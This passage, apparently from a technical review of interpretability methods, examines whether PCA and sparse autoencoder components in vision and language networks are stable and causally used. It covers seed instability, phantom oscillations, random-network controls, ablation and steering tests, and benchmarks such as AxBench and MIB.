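The order of the remaining methods is unsettled. NMF did well on activations after a ReLU but badly on embeddings with negative values, and ICA needed enough data and a reliable implementation. K-means has the highest interpretability index, but only in one early layer, and the index is close to the objective that k-means optimises. A stronger test would compare the methods on one deep layer, with the same number of components each, by how well people can predict responses to new images. It would include both ends of each principal component.

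## Do the components reflect the network, or the method and the sample?

Two runs of the same decomposition on the same network can return different components. PCA's results can change with a new sample of photographs, and an SAE's atoms can change with the random seed that sets its starting weights. Components that repeat across runs can also mislead, because PCA finds much the same patterns in almost any smooth data.

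### Unstable axes in a stable plane

Suppose activations vary independently along two directions, with variances of 1.00 and 0.98, but a sample gives a covariance of 0.02 instead of 0. The first component then turns away from its true direction by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = (2 × 0.02)/(1.00 − 0.98) = 2

so θ is about 32 degrees. If the variances are 1.00 and 0.50, the same error gives tan 2θ = 0.08, and θ is about 2 degrees.

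An error of 0.02 is typical of a sample of about 2,500 independent activations. Keeping the first pair within 2 degrees would take about 1.5 million independent activations, or even more patch tokens, because patches of the same photograph resemble one another.

The plane containing both directions moves much less. If the next component has a variance of 0.30, errors of 0.02 tilt the plane by about 2 degrees. The rotated component still has a true variance of 0.994, so reconstruction is barely worse, but a name that described the old axis may not describe the new one. These rotations contribute to PCA's low stability in the comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues.

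Climate scientists, who call principal components empirical orthogonal functions, often run into this problem. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same climate model from slightly different starting conditions. In observations of air pressure over the Southern Hemisphere, the second and third components differ by only about one percentage point of variance. Across 17 models, the share of runs in which these two patterns swapped places ranged from 0% to 93%, though the exact percentages depend heavily on which runs the analyst includes. Someone who compares "component 2" of two image networks could likewise be comparing two different patterns.

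North's test, which Shields and colleagues use, checks whether two axes can be separated by comparing the gap between their variances with the sampling error. This error is roughly λ√(2/n) for a variance λ and n independent samples. With 2,500 samples and a variance of 1, the error is 0.028, so a gap of 0.02 is too small to separate the axes, but a gap of 0.50 is more than enough.

### Signs and rotations

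A component's arbitrary sign does no harm within one fit, but it matters when a researcher combines fits, because v and −v average to zero. Shields and colleagues align signs with a reference pattern, which is more reliable than a rule such as "make the largest weight positive". In the component (0.71, −0.70), a tiny change in the data can make the second weight larger in magnitude, and the rule then reverses the sign of the whole component.

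Since the plane is more stable than its axes, a researcher can also choose new axes within it. Varimax does this by concentrating the weights. For components of length one, it maximises the sum of their inverse participation ratios. In a layer of four units, PCA might return

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

with a ratio of 0.25 each. Turning both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), with a ratio of 0.5 each. Each component now involves only two units. The rule also gives definite axes when the variances are equal, which PCA cannot do.

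Rotation keeps the components orthogonal but generally makes their coefficients correlated. If the analyst scales each component by its standard deviation before rotating, the coefficients stay uncorrelated but the components are no longer orthogonal. Shields and colleagues say that rotation produces more localised patterns, but that the choice of rotation is subjective.

Varimax also assumes that single units are meaningful, which is reasonable for pixels, and perhaps for units after a ReLU, but hard to justify in a transformer's residual stream. With as many components as units, it returns the units themselves, whatever the data, so the result depends on how many components the analyst keeps. Varimax also doesn't always single out one rotation. On the ring of 8 pixels, rotating the pair of one-cycle waves only shifts them round the ring, and every position scores the same.

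### Waves without an oscillation

The explanation for the wave-shaped components of photographs applies to anything that changes gradually along a line or over a grid. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives such waves for physical systems on a lattice where all positions are equivalent.

Such waves are easy to mistake for a real rhythm. In "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", Shinn (2023) showed that smooth signals, and copies of one signal shifted in time, produce oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss the paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

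*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) works through the shifted copies. Suppose every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t) at its own strength aᵢ. One component then describes all of them. If neuron i responds earlier by a small time τᵢ, its activity becomes

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The slope z′(t) is positive and then negative, so PCA returns a second component with one peak and one trough. Larger shifts add a third component, shaped like the second derivative z″(t). Together the components look like oscillations, although each neuron responded only once.

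Pure noise can do the same if it accumulates. In a long random walk through a space of many dimensions, every step is independent of the others, yet the coefficients on the first component follow half a cosine wave from the start of the walk to its end, and those on the second follow a full one. These two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance, so a component can explain a high share of the variance even when the data are only accumulated noise.

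Plotting the second coefficient against the first gives an arch, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Ecologists have long called such arches the horseshoe effect, in which sites along a single gradient, such as rising altitude, seem to vary in two ways.

In a table of patch tokens, the positions are rows, so the waves appear in the coefficients, which the DINO colour maps display. A projection never increases the distance between two tokens, so if their coefficients differ, their activations differ at least as much. This gives some reason to trust the maps, but the linearity of PCA does not fully rule out invented structure.

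But linearity does not make the chosen directions meaningful. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and in the random walk these are waves, even though every coefficient is an ordinary weighted sum. A map can also be smooth when the activations are not, because neighbouring patches may differ sharply along the hundreds of directions that the map leaves out.

A boundary that follows a rabbit's outline in picture after picture is better evidence than the maps' smoothness, because it is hard to explain by smoothness alone. Smooth data would produce a gradual change from one side of a lawn to the other anyway, whether the smoothness comes from position, from attention mixing neighbouring tokens or from the lawn itself.

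### How many SAE atoms return with a new seed?

SAE training can end in many different solutions with similar losses, and the random starting weights influence which one it reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximise their average similarity. They counted an atom as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

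For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms shared 42% of them. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 atoms shared 30%. In a set of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no partner in any of the other eight. Requiring a cosine of 0.7 for a match is lenient, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees.

Larger dictionaries and more active atoms per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs. Earlier studies found that over 90% of atoms recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty.

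Atoms without partners had less accurate descriptions on average, though some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest atom in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

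In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) took 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 and measured, for each atom, the share of the other SAEs that contained an atom with a similar decoder direction. The share averaged about 75%, and most atoms had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the test ignores the encoder. The dictionaries were also smaller, with 16,384 atoms.

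Unstable atoms, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired less often than stable ones and mattered less for reconstruction. Removing stable atoms did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable atoms also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms from different runs lie in similar subspaces. Each run seems to produce different axes for the same subspace, as happens with principal components of nearly equal variance. But that subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's. A random subspace of that size would capture the same share of a typical vector's squared length, so only overlap above that level is informative. In artificial data with known features, the SAEs also recovered a subspace without recovering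 the individual features in it, so this explanation is possible.

They then pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some atoms drifted back towards less repeatable directions, so unstable atoms can help reconstruction and are not simply noise.

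### Tying atoms to real activations

The seed matters for SAEs trained on vision networks too. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times and measured stability as the average cosine between matched atoms. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, even in a direction where no activations lie. An archetypal SAE builds its atoms in three steps.

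1. Run K-means on the activations and keep 32,000 cluster centres.
2. Make each atom a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.
3. In the relaxed version, add a correction to each atom, with a fixed upper limit on its length.

Training adjusts the weights and the corrections but not the centres. The relaxed version reconstructs about as well as a top-k SAE.

| Method on DINOv2, 2,000 atoms | Variance explained | Stability |
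|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a stability near 0.5 as a first sign that half of the concepts reappear with a new seed. The average alone can't establish this, because the score would be the same if every atom had turned by a moderate angle.

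Some of the large gain from 0.54 to 0.93 may come from the design. In the published code, the weights start from the same values in every run. If the runs also share their cluster centres, they begin with nearly the same dictionary. The archetypal atoms are also more alike than those of the top-k SAE. Their strongest common direction holds about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the top-k SAE, so even unrelated atoms may have a noticeable cosine similarity. A fairer score would subtract the similarity expected between unrelated atoms.

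A method could also return the same wrong atoms every time, so tests that go beyond repeatability matter more. One such test measures how closely the atoms align with the directions a classifier's last layer uses for its classes, where 1 is perfect. With 32,000 atoms, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.50 for a vision transformer and from 0.17 to 0.56 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. With 512 atoms, the same version did worse than the top-k SAE on ConvNeXt.

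Another test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects. For each object, the researchers found the component that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs reached an accuracy of about 94%, top-k SAEs 81% and PCA 80%. Always answering "absent" would be right in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the set, so the lower two scores are weaker than they look.

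### Splitting and merging with dictionary size

The analyst chooses the number of atoms, and this choice affects which features an SAE finds. Suppose terriers and spaniels are equally common, a network represents them as (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and the SAE may use one atom per image. With a single atom for both breeds, the best choice is a "dog" atom along (1, 0), which leaves 8% of the squared length unexplained. With two atoms, the SAE can represent each breed exactly and the "dog" atom disappears, but this doesn't make the one-atom dictionary wrong.

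Paulo and Belrose describe such splitting in language models, where several specific atoms in a larger SAE can replace one atom in a smaller one. A general atom may also remain but fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, an atom for words that begin with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate atom for that word activates instead. Conversely, Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who showed that atoms from dictionaries of different sizes can be merged, and who argued that SAE atoms are not canonical units of analysis.

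Two SAEs may therefore capture the same structure in the activations but share few atoms, because one divides a concept more finely than the other.

### Untrained networks

If a method finds equally interpretable components in a trained network and in one with random weights, their interpretability is not evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on versions of it with random weights. A language model then described each atom and used the description to judge which highlighted words in other texts activated it.

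For the largest model, the scores were similar with trained and random weights. They fell to near chance only when random noise replaced the model's usual input, with new noise drawn for each occurrence of a word. In smaller models, random weights did give lower scores than trained ones.

One possible explanation is that random layers preserve structure in the input. A given word enters a language model as the same vector each time, so an atom can respond to it even if the model is untrained. An untrained image network should likewise give similar activations to patches of similar colour or texture, so atoms for colours and textures would be weak evidence of training.

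The atoms of trained and random models still differed in a way the scores did not capture. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would, while most atoms in random models kept responding to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

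A version of *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) revised after Heap and colleagues' study compared the atoms directly. SAEs from trained and randomised models had little similarity to each other compared with SAEs from different trained models. The comparison kept only about 1% of atom pairs on average, so it may not describe the whole dictionaries. This low similarity is compatible with the similar scores, because two sets of atoms can be equally easy to describe and still respond to different things.

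### Random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained network and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three such restrictions on SAEs trained on language models. The first fixes the atoms at random directions and trains only the encoder. The second lets each atom move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder's directions and trains the atoms. The results below are for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

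| Measure | Fully trained | Atoms near random start | Random atoms | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one atom | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Atoms near their random start scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and fully trained atoms scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticising the scores and not judging SAEs themselves.

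The conclusion is sound, but the claim that the restricted SAEs match trained ones is too strong, because it relies on the best restricted version for each measure. In the paper's statistical tests, over three layers of two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing facts. The atoms near their random start are also less random than they sound, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction.

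Artificial data gave a stricter test because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. SAEs can thus miss rare features for much the same reason as PCA does, since frequent features contribute more to the total error.

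For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with random-weight SAEs on four layers of CLIP. They inspected images by eye at several levels of each atom's activation. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. The comparison gives no scores, so it doesn't measure how much training the SAE helps.

### Checks for a particular component

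A researcher can start by refitting the decomposition on repeated samples of whole images, drawn at random with replacement. The samples should contain whole images because treating patches of the same photograph as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Components that change from sample to sample should not be named. But resampling does not reveal phantom waves, because smooth data produce them in every sample.

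If individual principal components change between fits, the next step is to compare the subspaces they span. One measure of the overlap between two fits with k components each is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of components, one from each fit, divided by k. In the example with variances 1.00 and 0.98, the matched axes have a cosine of only 0.85, but both fits span the same plane, so the overlap is 1. Random subspaces in a layer of p units have an average overlap of k/p. For an SAE, this comparison makes sense only for groups of atoms, since the full dictionary usually spans the whole space.

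Researchers using SAEs should train several with different seeds and report how often each atom recurs. An atom that appears in only one run may still be real, but a claim about it needs other evidence. Repeating this with dictionaries of several sizes shows whether an atom splits or merges.

Shuffled data can show whether smoothness alone would create the structure, but only if the shuffle preserves the smoothness. Reordering whole tokens does not change PCA. Shuffling each unit's values separately breaks the correlations between units, but it also destroys the smoothness, so even phantom waves would look like real structure. It is better to shift each unit's map by a different random distance, wrapping values around at the edges. If the leading components account for no more variance in the real data than in the shifted data, smoothness is enough to explain them.

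The same pipeline should also run on an untrained network, with the same images and scores. Randomising the weights so that each matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training gives a stricter control than using the original starting weights, because Heap and colleagues found that such models resembled the trained ones more closely. The useful result is then the difference between the two networks, for example in how many components match a concept or how well people predict responses to new images.

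## Does the network use the component?

A component may have no effect on the network's output even if it matches a concept, has predictable responses and reappears with every new seed, because activations contain much information that the output does not depend on. To find out whether a component matters, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect on the output.

### Information that the output ignores

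Suppose a layer in a bird classifier has two units. The first is 1 if the bird has blue wings and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the bird is near water and 0 otherwise. The score for "blue jay" is 4 times the first unit, so changing the second unit doesn't affect it. The second unit's top images would still all show water, and its value would show without error whether the bird is near water. If blue-winged birds in the dataset are seldom near water, the second unit will even help predict the classifier's answers, although it doesn't contribute to them.

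A wide layer always has directions that don't affect the output. When a linear classifier turns 768 numbers into 200 scores, at least 568 dimensions have no effect on the scores. PCA and SAEs fit the activations without regard to the output, so neither avoids these dimensions.

Barez and colleagues recall that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built up a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They advise care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. Whether a network uses a component also depends on the task. DINOv2 has no labels of its own, so an atom may matter to a depth estimator trained on its activations but not to a classifier trained on the same activations.

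### Ways to change a component

An analyst can remove a component (ablation) or add more of it (steering). For a direction v of length one, steering replaces the activation a with a + αv, where α sets the size of the step.

Ablation requires a choice of replacement value. Kim and colleagues use the median over the dataset, which is zero for any atom that is active on fewer than half of the inputs. A dense component has no natural "off" value. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, uses activation patching instead. This method runs the network on a second input, records the component's value and inserts it into the run on the first input. The component then only takes values that the network actually produces.

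An SAE adds a complication, because its reconstruction differs from the activation even before anyone edits the code. The usual remedy has five steps.

1. Encode the activation x and decode the code to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Store the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change one coefficient from fᵢ to fᵢ′ and decode again.
4. Add e to the new reconstruction.
5. Run the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

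The edited activation is x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the atom. The edit therefore moves x only along dᵢ, and the reconstruction error does not affect it.

Leaving out step 4 can produce false results. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, inserted unedited SAE reconstructions into CLIP and DINO networks, and this lowered the loss in some layers. They suspect the SAE removes noise. An experimenter who edits an atom without restoring the error could mistake this improvement for an effect of the atom.

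### Deleting and inserting in order of importance

A single ablation tests one component. To test a whole ranking, researchers delete components from the most important to the least and record the output after each deletion, or start with none and insert them in the same order. A good ranking makes the output fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. Suppose four components contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a class score of 10. Deleting them in that order leaves 5, 2, 1 and 0, so the area under the deletion curve is 0.325 of the maximum, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random order.

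In this example the output is a sum, so removing a component changes it by exactly that component's contribution. Fel, Wang and colleagues note that their importance score for atoms is optimal for linear models under the standard criteria. With non-linear layers, the effect of removing a component may not match its contribution. If the output is the larger of two values and both are 5, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both reduces the output to 0. An ablation that has no effect may therefore mean that another component does the same job.

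Kim and colleagues applied both tests to three vision transformers, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They ranked neurons or SAE atoms across the layers by their estimated influence on the target class's score, and used the ranking to choose sets. In one test they replaced everything outside the chosen set with medians, and in the other they replaced the set itself. If the full network scores 12, the fully ablated one 2 and the chosen set alone 10, the set keeps (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 80% of the output.

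The table gives averages over sets of different sizes, in the order label-trained transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Set | Output kept by the set alone | Output lost without the set |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 25% / 25% / 25% | 81% / 83% / 88% |
| Chosen neurons | 61% / 43% / 32% | 94% / 94% / 95% |
| Random atoms | 30% / 28% / 27% | 78% / 90% / 84% |
| Chosen atoms | 94% / 85% / 82% | 99.6% / 99.8% / 99.7% |

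Removing a random set of components already destroys most of the output, so the network's failure without a chosen set is only weak evidence that the set is special. Preserving the output with the chosen set alone is much harder, and the chosen atoms did this far better than the chosen neurons. Part of this advantage comes from sparsity. An atom that is inactive on a photograph usually already has its median value, so replacing its value with the median has no effect, whereas the same replacement nearly always changes a dense neuron's value.

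How components are ranked matters as much as which components are used. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and when Kim and colleagues ranked neurons with uncorrected gradients in the label-trained network, the chosen neurons preserved 23% of the output, slightly less than random ones. They also averaged each atom over all image positions, so their sets show which atoms matter but not where in the image. The averaging does at least avoid relying on heatmaps, which are misleading about what "Elsewhere" features depend on.

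### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edited single SAE atoms to see how the classifier's answer changed. Their bird classifier is CLIP with a linear layer trained on 200 species, and is right on 79.9% of validation images. The SAE has 24,576 atoms and was fitted to patch tokens from layer 11 of 12.

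In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and identified the atoms that were strongest there. The top images for one atom showed blue feathers. When they suppressed this atom, the classifier predicted "Clark's nutcracker", a similar species without blue plumage. They show three more cases of this kind.

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
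| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new species lacks the suppressed marking, as expected if the atom encoded that marking. But a look-alike is also the most likely second choice after any disturbance. A gray kingbird resembles a tropical kingbird in most respects, so a random edit of the same size might produce the same prediction. Ruling this out would require showing that edits to random directions, or to atoms for other markings, either don't change the prediction or change it to something else. Stevens and colleagues do not report such a comparison for the birds.

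A second set of tests used DINOv2 with a linear layer that labels the regions of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" atom relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged, although the edit applied to every patch. Suppressing atoms for paintings and toilets had the same kind of effect. Suppressing a "car" atom removed the labels for the cars and also for a van, so the atom covers more than cars. With a "bed" atom suppressed, the layer labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table".

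How much the selectivity proves depends on what "suppress" means. If it means setting the coefficient to zero, the edit leaves patches where the atom is inactive unchanged by construction. The test is stricter if the new value is negative. The project's code, documented in OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, sets the coefficient to minus two times its highest observed value. If that highest value is 5, the new value is −10, so a sand patch at 3 moves by −13 along the atom and a patch without sand, at 0, moves by −10. Every patch in the picture then shifts by nearly the same amount, so the other labels could well have changed.

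The same documentation describes the controls that the bird examples lack. It compares a random direction, a random atom, an automatically chosen atom and a hand-picked atom, measuring the share of target patches and the share of other patches that change their label. A good atom changes the label of a large share of target patches and a small share of the others. The documentation lists no results.

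The published evidence thus consists of examples that people found by exploring the atoms by hand. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the revised version of the paper, calls its results "qualitative, falsifiable demonstrations". This is a fairer description than the original abstract's claim that SAEs can "reliably identify and manipulate" visual features. The examples show that some atoms affect the output as expected, but not how many do.

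### Global and local controls in image generators

In an image generator, the effect of an edit is visible in the generated image. Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image and are trained to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones.

GANSpace, from 2020, ran PCA on the generator's latent space, the space of vectors from which it builds images, and moved images along the components. The leading components made large changes, such as to the pose of a face or the viewpoint of a scene, but often changed other properties as well. This happens because a principal component can combine many coordinates. For example, a step of 2 along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) moves all four coordinates by 1, and if they affect pose, hair, mouth and background, all of these change. GANSpace could narrow an edit by applying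 it to only some of the generator's layers.

StyleSpace (2021) studied the individual channels that control the generator's feature maps, and found some that change one region, such as the hair, and leave most of the picture as it was. Changing the strength of a feature map affects the picture mainly where the map is active, so a single channel whose map is active everywhere would still change the whole picture. A property such as age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, so changing it may take several local channels together.

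Most recent work edits diffusion models. Olson and colleagues steer Stable Diffusion by changing SAE features in its text encoder, the part that turns the written prompt into numbers. They also automated the search for attributes people can recognise. The text encoder has no image positions, so editing a single concept there may alter the whole image. Olson and colleagues describe their method as complementary to SAEs placed inside the image-producing network, where activations have positions.

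Control does not seem to require a sparse code either. Joseph and colleagues examined an SAE for the encoder of Kandinsky, another image generator. People had already used this SAE successfully for steering, yet on average more than 120,000 of its atoms were active on a single cls token.

### Benchmarks on language models

The largest comparisons of PCA and SAEs as tools for intervention use language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model's answers towards them, using two sizes of Gemma-2. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore cannot score well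 by forcing in the concept at the expense of fluency.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only one that Wu and colleagues developed themselves came close. PCA and SAEs did not. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was also among the simplest. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at detection either.

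The PCA result is weak evidence about PCA in general, because Wu and colleagues fitted PCA only to texts that contain the concept, after subtracting their mean. This subtraction removes any shift that the concept causes in all of these texts, so the first component describes other differences between them. Fitting PCA to texts with and without the concept would avoid this.

The SAE result depends on the labels as well as the atoms. AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE atoms, so a wrong description makes a useful atom look bad. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, uses labels from Stack Exchange forums on two layers of the larger model and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, so the ranking of SAEs for steering is still open.

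MIB tests whether a method can locate a causal variable, such as the correct option in a four-option multiple-choice question. The researchers patch the proposed component from a second question into the first. If the component carries the variable, the answer should change in the way the second question implies, and other behaviour should stay the same. Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from labelled examples of such swaps, did best. SAE features were no better than single neurons.

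Later results suggest that methods work better when they do not rely on one fixed set of linear directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains on MIB from methods with non-linear functions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses mixtures of factor analysers, which divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. These mixtures beat SAEs by up to 15 points on multiple-choice questions, and on Gemma they also beat PCA.

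These results may not carry over to image networks, where a concept can occupy many patches at once. Korznikov and colleagues found that atoms kept close to random directions edited facts about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit therefore proves that a direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction as a unit, and this probably holds for image networks too.

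### Steps that leave the range of real activations

A network's later layers are trained on the activations that real images produce, and a large enough step along any direction takes an activation outside that range. Large steps also weaken the activation's original content, because most transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size. For example, if an activation has length 10 and the step is at right angles to it, a step of 10 leaves the original content at 71% of its strength after rescaling, and a step of 50 leaves it at 20%. A change in the output may then come from this weakening rather than from the added component.

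Small steps can also produce combinations of coefficients that never occur in real images. For example, if two coefficients are always equal in real images, as in (1, 1) and (2, 2), changing only one gives (2, 1). Activation patching has the same weakness, since each value comes from a real image but the combination may not.

Some steering methods deliberately move activations outwards. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this in CLIP by amplifying all the SAE atoms that are active on an image. Multiplying every coefficient by γ adds γ − 1 times the reconstruction's offset from the SAE's centre, so each image's activation moves further from the centre in the direction it already lies. This raised accuracy by up to about 4% on nine datasets without any labels. Moderate steps of this kind can therefore help a classifier, but the gain does not show that any single atom has the meaning people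 give it.

Moving towards a landmark is meant to keep the edited token within the range that sums of landmark mixtures can produce. The Minkowski representation hypothesis treats a token as such a sum, and a concept as a region around a landmark rather than an endless direction. In the earlier example, one group has the landmarks (0, 0) and (4, 0), the other has (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the token is (3, 1). Adding 3 along the first axis gives (6, 1), which is outside that range. Shifting the first group's weights towards (4, 0) gives at most (4, 1) and leaves the second group's contribution unchanged.

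The shift must stay within one group, because moving the whole token in a straight line to (4, 0) would also erase the second group's contribution. In a real network, however, one layer's activations are not generally enough to identify the groups, and even a straight line between two real tokens can leave the range of real activations, as it did in DINOv2. A landmark therefore limits the length of a step but does not guarantee that every point along it is realistic.

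The evidence that regions help comes from language models, where the mixtures in *From Directions to Regions* often steered better than SAEs. For image networks, a simple check on an edit made by any method is to compare the edited activation's distance from the nearest real activations with the usual distance between neighbouring real activations. If the edited activation lies much further out, a smaller step that has the same effect on the output is better evidence about how the network handles photographs.
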